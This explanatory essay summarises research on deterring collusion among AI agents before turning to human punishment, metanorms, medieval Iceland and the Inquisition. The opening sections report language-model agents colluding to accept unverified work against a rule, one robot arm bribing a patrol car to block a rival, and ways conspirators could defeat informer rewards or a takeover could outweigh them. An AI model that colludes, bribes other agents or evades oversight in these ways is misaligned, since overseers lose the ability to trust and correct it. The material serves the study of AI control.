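*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out how large the reward for informing would have to be in groups of robots or other machines that share out paid tasks. Every agent hands over a deposit, *D*, when it joins. If *n* agents collude and one of them informs, the informer receives the others' deposits, a total of (*n* − 1) × *D*. Informing pays if this is more than the agent would earn by colluding.

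In the worst case, the colluders take all the tasks and divide them equally. If the tasks bring a total profit of *P*, each colluder earns *P*/*n*, so the deposit must be at least

*D* = *P* / (*n* × (*n* − 1)).

The required deposit is half the total profit for two colluders and a twentieth for five. A pair is again the hardest group to break up, because the informer collects only one deposit. A deposit of half the total profit is therefore enough for a group of any size. Liu and colleagues prove that with this deposit, every rational agent would rather report than collude.

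The scheme was tested in simulations with ten agents controlled by language models, two to five of which could collude. Without a deposit, the agents always colluded. With the models' randomness set to its minimum, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000, while DeepSeek V3.2 needed 2,000. The simulation had 1,000 tasks worth 100 each, so if the tasks cost nothing to do, the formula would require a deposit of 50,000. It is encouraging that much smaller deposits deterred the models, but this also means that they were not behaving like the agents in the proof.

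In another test, AI models controlled two robot arms that competed to pick up blocks and a robot car that patrolled nearby. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profits for blocking the other arm, and the car started an auction between the two arms. With the scheme, the models avoided collusion, and some looked for chances to report it.

### Where the rewards may fail

The scheme depends on concealing who informed, because otherwise conspirators could demand their own deposit from each member and confiscate it from anyone who talked. Liu and colleagues have informers use a ring signature, which proves that a message came from a member of a group without revealing which one. When they removed this protection, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%.

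With ten agents in the system, an outsider has a one in ten chance of guessing the informer, but the other conspirators know more than an outsider. If only two agents knew about a plot and one of them is exposed, it can be fairly sure the other informed. Larger groups could punish an informer without identifying it by agreeing to destroy every member's deposit if anyone exposes the plot.

The scheme also depends on each agent wanting the reward for itself. Copies with the same goal would gain nothing by moving deposits from one copy to another, and would lose whatever they expected the plot to bring. An AI can't confess to collusion it doesn't know about, and Idowu and colleagues point out that an AI may collude unknowingly if it has learned a pattern of behaviour that happens to match that of others.

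Liu and colleagues' scheme pays nothing for reports made after the damage begins, so an agent can't profit from a plot and then collect a reward for exposing it. The manager checks an early report by watching whether the accused do what the informer predicted. If they drop the plan, the report counts as false and the informer loses a second deposit, paid when it made the accusation. But if they carry out the plan quickly enough, the manager may learn the truth too late to stop them.

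Takeover is the hardest case. A deposit can deter an agent from cheating on tasks, but it is small compared with a share of the universe. An AI that expected humans to lose power also would not expect to be paid. Humans would have to offer much more and convince the AI that they would pay. Liu and colleagues also assume the manager is honest.

Idowu and colleagues warn that large rewards may also lead agents to accuse rivals falsely, or to take turns colluding and confessing. Penalties can also fail to deter an agent if a developer can restart it under a new identity. Liu and colleagues use the informer's second deposit to discourage false accusations, but this works only if the manager can usually tell a true report from a false one.

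### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Rewards and penalties can break up collusion only if it depends on incentives. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether it does, using a game from Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026). Cahyono reports that the earlier study found collusion in 94% of runs across ten language models. It began either with an explicit agreement or with one agent privately relaxing the rule.

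In the game, two agents, Alice and Bob, each check a short computer program for bugs. They then exchange a few messages and decide whether to accept or reject each other's work. A rule lets an agent accept only after reading its partner's complete record of the work. But the records are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, and messages are limited to 200 characters, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject everything.

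The rewards favour breaking the agreement. An agent gets 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is correct, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on the agent's work is correct. When both agents have done their work properly, they get 20 points each if both accept and nothing if both reject. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both accept.

This is a mild form of collusion, since the agents are adapting to an impossible rule and the work they accept is often correct. It also differs from a prisoner's dilemma because neither agent has an incentive to betray the other. If Bob's work is correct, Alice gains 10 points by accepting it whether or not Bob accepts hers.

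Cahyono let pairs of agents play until they had colluded twice, then saved each pair's history. There were 45 histories, 15 each from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Cahyono then resumed the same histories under different conditions, in an experiment with 1,325 runs. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next few episodes.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
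|---|---|---|---|
| None; reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New partner, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
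| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude. The reward was therefore needed to start collusion but not to keep it going. Pairs that had begun with an explicit agreement were no quicker to stop than the others. The penalty made little difference by itself. An audit message that named the violation sharply reduced collusion in GPT-6-Luna but had much less effect on the other two models.

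These rates may overstate how persistent collusion usually is, because Cahyono used only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. In a small trial in which GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of checking programs, collusion also continued after the reward stopped without notice, but announcing the change nearly ended it.

### The newcomer

Cahyono simulated replacing a partner by wiping one agent's memory and leaving the other's intact. After the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work in any of the three models, while its experienced partner still did so in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. The experienced agent thus kept breaking the rule without its former partner, but did not get the newcomer to join in. In GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, the newcomer had some influence on the experienced agent, which accepted unverified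 work less often than it had with its former partner.

When the reward continued, the newcomer refused at first, then learned that accepting was rewarded. Its partner was already accepting, so the pair colluded as soon as the newcomer accepted. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek colluded so readily that an experienced partner made no difference.

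Collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs even after the partner was replaced with a different model. Using different models is therefore weak protection when every model gets the same reward for breaking a rule, because each can learn to break it on its own.

### Memory and its repair

Wiping both agents' memories after the reward had stopped ended collusion in every history, which supports Drexler's advice to use AIs that remember nothing of earlier tasks. But removing only part of the memory usually did not end collusion. Cahyono separately deleted the agents' past messages, private notes and the reasons given for earlier verdicts. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deletion, and stopped only when Cahyono deleted GPT-6-Luna's past messages.

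In a small trial with five histories, GPT-6-Luna had access to only its last five episodes. Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of its memory, and had disappeared by the fourth episode after the reward stopped. With a full memory, collusion continued at the same rate for all ten episodes. The agents seem to have needed a record of the episodes in which accepting was rewarded to keep colluding.

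Fixing the cause of the collusion was the most reliable remedy. Cahyono removed the limit on messages so that the agents could send complete records. He also planted faults in Bob's work. Agents that had been colluding now read the records and rejected the work. Alice accepted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, compared with none when both agents started fresh. But Cahyono knew the cause because it was built into the game, and it might be much harder to find in a real company.

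The repair also shows that the agents were not accepting blindly. In another test, Cahyono took histories from before the collusion began, mostly rejections, and changed the rule so that a summary was enough. The agents accepted in 88 of 90 first verdicts. They had learned to treat a summary as good enough when the full record could not be sent, and that habit persisted.

Loyalty did not hold the pairs together either. In a further trial, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether they had received their partner's complete record, and warned them that their partner would lose 10 points for a truthful "no". The colluding agents answered truthfully all 60 times.

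Cahyono reports no case of an agent punishing its partner for refusing to collude, although the game allowed it. While the reward lasted, an agent that rejected its partner's correct work lost 10 points, and so did the partner. Agents had little reason to do this, because each did better by accepting whatever its partner did. Habit and memory were enough to sustain this kind of collusion, but they would be much less reliable in a plot whose members could each gain by betraying the others.

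## How punishment holds a human group to its rules

People who live together can often gain by betraying one another. If villagers who share a pasture agree to limit their herds, each family would still profit from keeping one more cow. Habit and goodwill restrain some of them, but most villages also punish cheats. For punishment to work, somebody has to notice the breach, and somebody has to take the trouble to punish it. The expected penalty also has to outweigh the gain, to deter others from copying the cheat.

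A villager who thinks only of profit will keep the rule if

chance of punishment × penalty > cost of complying,

where the cost of complying is whatever the villager gives up by not cheating. Suppose an extra cow earns 10 silver coins a year and the fine for keeping one is 50. If neighbours notice half of all extra cows and report 60% of those they notice, the chance of punishment is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The expected fine is then 15 coins, and cheating doesn't pay. If neighbours report only 30% of the cows they notice, the expected fine falls to 7.5 coins and cheating pays. The village could restore the balance by raising the fine to 67 coins, but neighbours may be less willing to report a cheat if the fine would ruin the family.

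### Why would anyone bother to punish?

Suppose each extra cow eats 20 coins' worth of grass, and twenty families share the loss equally. Reporting the cow takes time and causes bad feeling, which a neighbour would give 4 coins to avoid. A report saves the village 20 coins but saves the neighbour only 1, so each neighbour does best to let somebody else report.

A free-rider is a member who enjoys what the group provides without taking on a share of the burden. The owner of the extra cow free-rides on the pasture, and a neighbour who keeps the rule but never reports anyone free-rides on other people's reports. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they help to provide it. Cooperators who leave punishment to others can therefore exploit those who punish.

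Sigmund's 2007 review, *Punish or perish?*, explains how this could undo cooperation over time if people imitate whoever is doing well. In a population of punishers, a few defectors would be punished from all sides and soon disappear. But people who cooperate without punishing would do as well as the punishers while there were no defectors, and better whenever a few turned up. Their numbers would grow until too few punishers remained to stop the defectors from taking over.

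Punishment is also hard to get started. A few punishers in a population of defectors would have to punish almost everyone they met and would lose a lot by doing so, while each defector would barely be affected. Sigmund describes a possible solution from the political scientist James Fowler that relies on people being free to stay out of joint projects. When defectors are common, joint work brings little benefit and most people avoid it. Cooperation and punishment can then reappear among the few who still take part.

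Another answer is to punish those who fail to punish others, which is called second-order punishment. A rule that requires it is called a metanorm. Suppose the village fines people 10 coins for keeping quiet about a cow, and catches half of those who do. Silence then costs 5 coins on average and reporting costs 4, so neighbours will report. But somebody has to fine the silent neighbour, which takes time and causes bad feeling too. That person faces the same problem the neighbour did, and a third level of punishment would only pass it on to someone else.

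Henrich and Boyd's solution relies on people's tendency to copy what most others do. Each higher level of punishment is used less often, so people gain less by shirking it. At some level the gain is so small that even a weak tendency to conform outweighs it, and punishment at that level can then support the levels below. Sigmund objects that conformity protects common habits but makes it harder for rare ones to spread, so it cannot explain how punishment began. He also reports that experiments had found no evidence of punishment at these higher levels.

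### Axelrod's norms game

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a computer simulation to test whether metanorms could keep a rule alive. Twenty simulated players each got an opportunity to cheat in every round. A player who cheated gained 3 points, and each of the others lost 1. Each time, the program randomly set the probability of seeing the cheating, which was the same for all the other players. A player who saw it could give up 2 points to make the cheater lose 9.

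Each player had two traits. Boldness determined how much risk of being seen the player would accept, and vengefulness was the probability that the player would punish a cheat it saw. After every four rounds, the most successful players left two descendants each, the least successful left none, and the rest left one. Random mutations occasionally changed a trait.

The inequality shows that whether cheating was worthwhile depended heavily on vengefulness. If all nineteen others punished every cheat they saw, a cheat could expect to lose 19 × 9 = 171 points multiplied by the chance that any given one of them was watching. Cheating would be worthwhile only if that chance was below 3/171, or about 1.8%. If they punished one in ten of the cheats they saw, it would be worthwhile at any chance up to about 17.5%.

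But vengeful players lost points whenever they punished someone, so they tended to leave fewer descendants. Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations. The runs ended in quite different ways, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse. He then added a metanorm, which let players punish anyone they saw ignoring a cheat, again losing 2 points to take away 9. This time, the norm took hold in all five runs.

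Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both versions and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Without the metanorm, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded. With the metanorm, the norm was in place in nearly every run after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed in the long run too.

The norm failed because nearly everyone had come to follow it. The few remaining breaches were ones that others were unlikely to see. A player who did see one could safely ignore it, because others were equally unlikely to notice that the breach had gone unpunished. Less vengeful players then had a slight advantage and multiplied, and when bolder players appeared, too few vengeful players were left to punish them. Galan and Izquierdo found that raising the gain from cheating from 3 points to 10 made the norm more secure. More cheating gave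 players more chances to catch those who failed to punish it.

The metanorm also needed very large penalties. In one round, a player could gain 3 points by cheating but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo considered this unrealistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but rarely at those who don't grumble. When one player punished another for failing to punish, both lost points. Galan and Izquierdo divided both losses by ten, and the norm quickly collapsed. Changing the rule for which players left descendants could also make collapse much more likely.

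The assumption that a single trait governed both kinds of punishment also helped the metanorm, because a player who punished silent witnesses then had to punish cheats too. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link, because players could then follow the rule without taking a loss to enforce it. The simulations therefore give only weak support to the idea that second-order punishment can sustain a rule by itself.

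### Making punishment cheaper

People can also solve the problem by punishing in ways that take less from the punisher. A villager who refuses to lend a plough to a known cheat punishes the cheat and keeps the plough. Sigmund describes an experiment in which players took part in a group project and, between rounds, could give money to one another. Players could punish a free-rider at no cost by withholding a gift. They still used costly punishment, but less often, and they aimed it more accurately at free-riders. It also raised contributions more. Withholding help based on reputation works only if people know how others have behaved, which is easier in a village than in a city of strangers.

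Punishers can also reduce their losses by acting together. Scientific American describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which people punish only if enough others are willing to join in. With *n* punishers, each expects to lose *k*/*n*ᵃ, where *k* is the loss to someone who punishes alone and *a* is greater than 1. If *k* is 8 and *a* is 2, a lone punisher loses 8, two punishers lose 2 each, and four lose 0.5 each. The total loss also falls, from 8 to 4 to 2, because an outnumbered target is less likely to fight back. The punishment can be gossip or shunning as well as violence. Waiting for others also keeps the first few punishers from having to confront a population of defectors by themselves.

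Larger communities usually pay officials to punish. If the twenty families hired a warden for 40 coins a year, each would owe 2 coins, and no neighbour would have to start a quarrel. Shirkers would also be easier to catch, because a family that failed to pay the warden would stand out every year, while a player in Axelrod's simulation who was unwilling to punish could go unnoticed as long as nobody cheated. The village would still have to stop the warden from taking bribes or overlooking relatives' cows.

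### Paying to punish strangers

Theories that assume people are selfish predict less punishment than people actually carry out. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed this in 2002 with a public goods game, in which players decide how much of their own money to put into a shared project. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens. Every token a player contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so it returned 1.6 tokens to the group but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. If everyone contributed everything, each would end up with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributed, each would keep 20. If one player gave nothing while the other three gave everything, that player would end up with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each.

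In some rounds, players could punish one another after seeing what each had contributed, paying one token to take three from somebody else. The players were anonymous and changed groups after every round, so no two met twice. Punishing a free-rider might improve that person's behaviour, but only the strangers in their later groups would benefit. A selfish player would therefore never punish, and selfish free-riders would have nothing to fear.

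The players punished anyway. According to Sigmund, when punishment wasn't possible, players started by contributing slightly more than half of what they had, and contributions then declined over six rounds. When punishment was possible, contributions started close to 60% and quickly rose to almost 100%. But average income was usually lower with punishment, because each act of it cost both the punisher and the punished money. Sigmund expects this to change in longer games, since the threat of punishment may be enough once most people cooperate.

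In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) tested whether people elsewhere would behave the same way. They ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, keeping each group together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The table gives the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in eight of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
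|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them. It made no statistically significant difference in the other five.

The cities differed only slightly in how harshly students punished free-riders, but much more in antisocial punishment, Herrmann and colleagues' term for punishing people who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Students in Boston rarely did this, but students in some other cities punished generous players as harshly as free-riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities. Free-riders also had less reason to contribute more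 if they could expect to be punished for it.

Revenge probably explains part of this. Students who were punished in one round tended to punish high contributors more in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Some students may also have resented people who made them look bad, or wanted to earn more than everyone else.

Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people tolerated tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging more, and in countries where the rule of law was weaker. This suggests that informal punishment works best alongside trusted courts and police. However, a comparison of students from 16 cities cannot show that weak courts cause people to punish cooperators.

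Not all punishment that fits the definition of antisocial is perverse. Suppose a group contributes 12 tokens on average, and a player who gave 5 punishes another who gave 8. The punishment is antisocial because the target gave more than the punisher, but the target also gave less than average and might respond by giving more. Fu and Putterman consider an alternative definition that separates "perverse" punishment from normal punishment in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*. Herrmann and colleagues also accept that some punishers may have wanted to encourage larger contributions, since in most cities antisocial punishment was milder for the most generous players.

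Higher contributions do not always make a group richer. Before subtracting losses from punishment, a player earns on average 20 tokens plus 0.6 for each token of the average contribution, which comes to 30.8 tokens in Boston with punishment and 25.6 without it. Each token a player spends on punishment also takes three from the target, so the group loses four. Boston's students therefore gained overall only if they each spent less than about 1.3 tokens per round on punishing. In Athens, contributions were slightly lower with punishment, so any spending on it made the students poorer.

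### "Or anything else"

Punishment can also support a rule that benefits nobody. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson showed this with a mathematical model in their 1992 paper, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups."

Boyd and Richerson found two ways in which punishment could sustain cooperation. In the first, some people gain more from making others cooperate than they lose by punishing them. But others leave the punishing to them, so punishers remain a limited part of the population. In the second, people follow a strategy they called moralistic: they keep the rule, punish those who break it, and punish those who fail to punish. If almost everyone does this and the penalties are large enough, nobody can gain by behaving differently.

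The second result does not depend on what the rule requires. Another village might require every family to burn 10 coins' worth of hay each midsummer, with the same fines as in the village with the pasture. A family that keeps its hay saves 10 coins but faces an expected fine of 15, so it burns the hay. A neighbour who sees unburnt hay can report it at a cost of 4 coins, or keep quiet and face an expected fine of 5, so the neighbour reports it. Each family does best to obey and to make others obey, even though the burning costs every family 10 coins a year and benefits no one.

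The inequality includes the chance of punishment, the penalty and the burden of complying, but not any benefit to the group. Reliable punishment of rule-breakers is therefore not evidence that a community's rules are good. For centuries, European gentlemen who refused a duel risked contempt and exclusion, and this helped preserve a custom that killed many of them.

A family that realises burning hay does no good cannot end the custom by setting an example, because it would just pay the fine. It also could not easily introduce a better custom that conflicted with the old one. But the custom would collapse if enough people stopped enforcing it at the same time. With a fine of 50 coins and half of all breaches noticed, a family is better off burning its hay only if neighbours report more than 40% of the breaches they notice. They now report 60%, so if a third of those reports stopped, families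 could begin to keep their hay. The same threshold applies to the other village's rule against grazing extra cows, so a general reluctance to report neighbours would end the harmful custom in one village but allow overgrazing to ruin the pasture in the other.

Boyd and Richerson's model shows that harmful rules can last, but it doesn't show how common they are. A village that burns its hay may grow poorer than its neighbours, lose people to them or copy their customs. Real villagers can also meet and agree to abolish the rule, which the model does not allow for. These remedies may be slow or dangerous, particularly if the village punishes people for questioning the custom. People also sometimes enforce rules they privately reject.

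### Outlaws in medieval Iceland

For more than three centuries, Iceland enforced its laws without a king, an army or a police force. Settlers founded a national assembly, the Althing, in about 930. It made laws and held courts, but it had no officials to carry out their judgments. If someone killed a farmer, the farmer's relatives had to bring the case and enforce the verdict themselves, usually with the help of a chieftain.

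The law made killers easier to identify by requiring them to announce the deed soon afterwards at a nearby house. Someone who concealed a killing was guilty of murder, which Icelanders considered far more shameful than an open killing. Many cases ended with compensation paid to the victim's family. In others, the court imposed lesser outlawry, which usually meant three years' exile, or full outlawry. A full outlaw lost all property and the protection of the law, and anyone could kill them without paying compensation.

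The outlaw's friends and relatives might still have offered food and a bed, so *Grágás*, the collection of Iceland's early laws, forbade people to feed, transport or otherwise help a full outlaw. Those who broke this rule risked outlawry themselves. This second-order punishment could make an outlaw's own supporters a danger to the outlaw. The law also spread the work of punishment by allowing anyone to kill the outlaw, and prosecutors could offer a reward for doing so.

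*Grettir's Saga*, written down about three centuries after the events it describes, shows both the strength of this system and its limits. The Althing outlaws Grettir for burning a house with people inside. The saga presents the fire as an accident, but Grettir is abroad during the trial and cannot defend himself. His enemies offer a reward for killing him and promise other outlaws their freedom if they do it. Two of these outlaws gain his trust and try to murder him, but he kills them both. Relatives and friends shelter him at times, while others stay away because they fear the consequences. He survives for nearly twenty years before his enemies kill him on a remote island. The saga is literature and may have invented many of these details, but its plot depends on the real law, which banned helping an outlaw whether or not the verdict was just.

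Enforcement depended on the prosecutor being strong enough to confront the accused. A poor family could transfer its claim to a chieftain, who might take much of the compensation. If the accused also had a powerful protector, the outcome could depend on which side brought more armed men. In *Njál's Saga*, the prosecution of the men who burned Njál and his family in their home fails over points of procedure, and the two sides fight a battle at the Althing.

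The problem grew worse as power became more concentrated. By the early thirteenth century, a few families controlled most of the chieftaincies. A leading chieftain could shelter an outlaw openly, because neighbours who tried to punish him would have had to go to war. Even a severe penalty for sheltering outlaws could not deter someone who had almost no chance of suffering it. The families fought each other for decades, and the king of Norway, who wanted to rule Iceland, recruited some of their leaders. Between 1262 and 1264, the Icelanders agreed to accept his rule and pay him taxes, and royal officials later took over much of the work of enforcing the law.

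## How heretics are punished and unpopular rules survive

Heresy, a belief that contradicts a religion's official teaching, is harder to detect than killing or overgrazing because it often leaves no evidence and no victim. A heretic can also obey every outward rule, so good behaviour doesn't prove loyalty. Authorities who want to punish dissent therefore have to rely on what people say, on informers and on tests of loyalty such as oaths.

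Oaths are a weak test of loyalty because disloyal people can swear them too. Some oaths therefore require people to swear that they are sincere. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) mentions that employees of the University of California had to swear to support the constitution "without any mental reservation".

Informers make mistakes, and some have grudges. Suppose a town of 1,000 people contains ten secret heretics. Informers report half of them, but wrongly report 2% of everyone else. The authorities then hear about five heretics and about twenty innocent people. Unlike theft, heresy leaves no stolen goods to search for, so the authorities can do little more than look for another witness. If they act only when two equally reliable witnesses independently name the same person, they catch, on average, two or three heretics and fewer than one innocent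 person. But witnesses often know whom others have already accused, so their reports may not be independent.

### The Spanish Inquisition

The Spanish Inquisition (1478–1834) was a Church court under the indirect control of the Crown. It tried baptised Christians for offences including secretly practising Judaism or Islam, holding Protestant beliefs, blasphemy and witchcraft. *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution* (Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth, 2021) reports that more than a quarter of its trials were for "heretical propositions", which could be anything from a work of theology to a careless remark.

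The Inquisition had sixteen regional tribunals in Spain, each headed by three inquisitors. The inquisitors could not watch everyone, so they depended on local clergy, unpaid helpers called familiares, and ordinary people who informed on one another. A trial began with a secret denunciation. If the prosecutor and the tribunal both thought the case was strong enough, the tribunal arrested the accused and held them in its own jail. The main evidence usually came from relatives and acquaintances.

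The inquisitors then had to find out what the accused believed. *The Trial of Faith in the Spanish Inquisition* (Dedieu and Knutsen, 2023) quotes a legal authority of the time who wrote that in heresy "even the thought itself is punishable". Inquisitors could hold defendants indefinitely and question them as often as they liked. They could torture defendants in cases of serious heresy, although in theory a confession counted only if the defendant did not withdraw it afterwards.

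Many trials nevertheless ended in a reprimand, a small fine or a religious penance, and inquisitors abandoned others without a verdict. Dedieu and Knutsen argue that this was because the trial was also a form of confession. The inquisitors wanted heretics to repent and return to the Church, so they paid close attention to defendants' character and behaviour. A heretic had to have a change of heart, or at least convince the judges of one, whereas a thief can satisfy the law by returning the goods, whatever he thinks of property.

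Mercy also helped the inquisitors gather information. During "times of grace", people who denounced themselves escaped criminal penalties and received only penance. The tribunal could use what they confessed against their accomplices, or against the penitents themselves if they had left something out.

The Inquisition announced many of its sentences at large public ceremonies called autos de fe. Penitents renounced their errors there, and the tribunal handed those condemned to death over to the secular authorities, who burned them. Some penitents had to wear a marked garment called a sanbenito. As Henry Charles Lea (1907) describes in volume 3 of *A History of the Inquisition of Spain*, churches later displayed these garments, which kept a family's disgrace in public view.

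The Inquisition also had to cover its expenses and the inquisitors' salaries with fines and confiscated property, which gave it a reason to look for heresy among the rich. Juan Antonio Llorente, a former Inquisition secretary who wrote its history in the early nineteenth century, thought money was the Inquisition's main motive. The modern historian Henry Kamen has argued against this view.

Drelichman and colleagues estimate that the Inquisition held about 136,000 trials, or some 380 a year across Spain, so any one person was unlikely to face one. They quote an inquisitors' guide on the main purpose of trials and executions, which was to achieve the public good and "put fear into others". When punishment is unlikely, it deters people only if it is frightening and they hear about it.

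### Turning members into informers

A trial in the Italian town of Giaveno in 1335 shows how pressure can break a group's silence. An inquisitor was looking for Waldensians, members of a religious movement that valued poverty and preaching and did not recognise the authority of local bishops. *Endogenous dynamics of denunciation* (Estévez, Salihović and Sgourev, 2024) uses the trial register to work out who named whom, and when.

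The inquisitor spent the first ten days interviewing priests and other local people, then offered leniency to anyone who came forward within three days. The offer produced only a few names, mostly of people the informers were not close to. He summoned twelve suspects, and the nine who appeared denied everything. He then tortured Iohannes Gauterii, who named 65 people over two days. Thirteen more suspects gave no names, but two more men named people under torture. Within a few days, everyone who appeared was naming others, although the notary recorded only four instances of torture in the whole trial. Many had already denied any involvement and could be charged with perjury if someone else told the truth.

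By the end, 110 witnesses had made 829 denunciations, about 65% of them of fellow members of the movement and 10% of relatives. Witnesses protected their families longest. Compared with first-time witnesses, those who had testified before had more than three times the odds of naming a relative, but only 65% higher odds of naming a fellow member.

The later testimony contained little new information. Witnesses increasingly named people whom others had already denounced, whom the inquisitor had publicly summoned, or who had fled. This let them appear cooperative without putting anyone new in danger. Because the witnesses were not independent, ten accusations against one person might be little better evidence than one.

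### Effects after two centuries

To find out whether persecution had lasting effects, Drelichman and colleagues collected 67,521 records of the Spanish Inquisition's trials and linked most of them to modern municipalities. They measured persecution as the share of years with surviving records in which at least one local person was on trial. They estimated each municipality's income today from its brightness at night.

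In Spain, median income per person was €19,450 in places with no recorded Inquisition trials, but less than €18,000 in places where the Inquisition had been active in more than three years out of four. Drelichman and colleagues estimate that without the Inquisition, Spain's annual output today would be 4.1% higher, or €811 more per person. People in more heavily persecuted places also go to church more, have less education and are less willing to say that most people can be trusted. Drelichman and colleagues suggest that secret denunciations taught people not to trust their neighbours, and that the Inquisition's suspicion of educated people discouraged learning.

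The records cover only 44% of the possible combinations of tribunal and year. About half of all municipalities have no record of a trial, but this may only mean that the documents are lost. Data on trust exist for only 1,150 of the 8,122 municipalities, and all the factors in the analysis together explain just 5% of the differences in trust between them.

Persecuted places might also have been poorer to begin with, so Drelichman and colleagues checked this using early hospitals as a sign of wealth. Persecution was five times as intense in Castilian municipalities with a hospital as in those without one, so the Inquisition does not seem to have concentrated on poor places. Taking hospitals into account reduced the estimated effect on income by a third. The check is reasonable, but most of the hospitals date from several decades after the Inquisition began, and Drelichman and colleagues accept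 that they cannot strictly prove cause and effect.

### Popular hatred or official ambition

Historians disagree about whether persecution came mainly from ordinary people or from officials. In *The Formation of a Persecuting Society* (1987), R. I. Moore blamed officials for the persecution that spread through western Europe in the eleventh and twelfth centuries. Heretics, Jews and lepers had little in common, but the authorities began to treat all of them as dangerous around the same time. Moore argued that the educated clerks who served kings and bishops increased their own power by identifying and pursuing such enemies. He thought that ordinary people often tolerated or even admired heretical preachers. But crowds did sometimes kill heretics. Around 1114, a mob in the French town of Soissons burned several prisoners while the bishop was away asking for advice.

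David Nirenberg objected to the idea that a persecuting mentality grew steadily over the centuries. In *Communities of Violence* (1996), a study of fourteenth-century Aragon and southern France, he argued that people attacked minorities for particular local reasons. Some attacks on Jews, for example, were partly a protest against the king and his officials, who protected Jews and taxed them. Peter Biller has criticised Moore's later work for treating the organised heresy of the Cathars as largely the invention of its persecutors.

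In Spain, popular hatred of Jews who had converted to Christianity came before the Inquisition. Haliczer (1990), in *Inquisition and Society in the Kingdom of Valencia, 1478-1834*, describes how the converts' enemies used this widespread hostility to keep them off city councils and out of cathedral posts. Some converts even supported an inquisition, hoping that a court would punish the few who secretly practised Judaism and that mobs would then stop attacking all converts. But Castile did not get a lasting inquisition until Ferdinand and Isabella were secure on the throne. In Valencia, the new tribunal needed strong royal protection. After it lost a series of disputes with local institutions from the 1550s, the Crown largely abandoned it, and it had to adapt to local interests to survive.

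The two explanations are compatible. Mobs can kill people on their own, but a persecution that kept files and paid salaries for 350 years needed officials. Those officials could not have found many heretics without neighbours who were willing to inform on them.

### Saying what nobody believes

Some rules survive even though most people privately dislike them. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) describes how Kuran applied this idea to the Soviet Union. People hid their opposition to communism because they feared their neighbours would denounce them. Many of those neighbours were pretending for the same reason, so the regime seemed far more popular than it was.

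In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch published an experiment on how readily people agree with something they can see is false. Participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People who answered alone almost never got it wrong. But in some rounds, several actors posing as participants first gave the same wrong answer. The real participants then agreed with them 32% of the time, and 74% did so at least once.

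A rule that depends only on such pretence may be fragile. In Hans Christian Andersen's "The Emperor's New Clothes", everybody admires nonexistent clothes until a child laughs. The rule is more secure if people would punish the child. True believers have an obvious reason to do this, but people who reject the rule may do it too, which is called false enforcement. Centola and colleagues suggest that they do it to look sincere, because someone who merely obeys might be suspected of pretending.

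### A few believers among a thousand

Centola and colleagues tested this idea in a computer simulation of 1,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few were true believers who always obeyed the rule and put pressure on neighbours who broke it. The rest disliked the rule, with convictions that ranged in strength from just above 0 to 0.38. The pressure on each person was the share of neighbours enforcing the rule minus the share enforcing the opposite. Disbelievers obeyed if

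pressure > conviction,

and enforced the rule themselves if

pressure > conviction + 0.125.

The extra 0.125 represents the trouble of enforcing a rule. If two of a person's eight neighbours enforce it and none opposes it, the pressure is 0.25. Someone with a conviction of 0.2 will then obey the rule but not enforce it. A third enforcing neighbour raises the pressure to 0.375, so this person starts enforcing it too, which increases the pressure on others.

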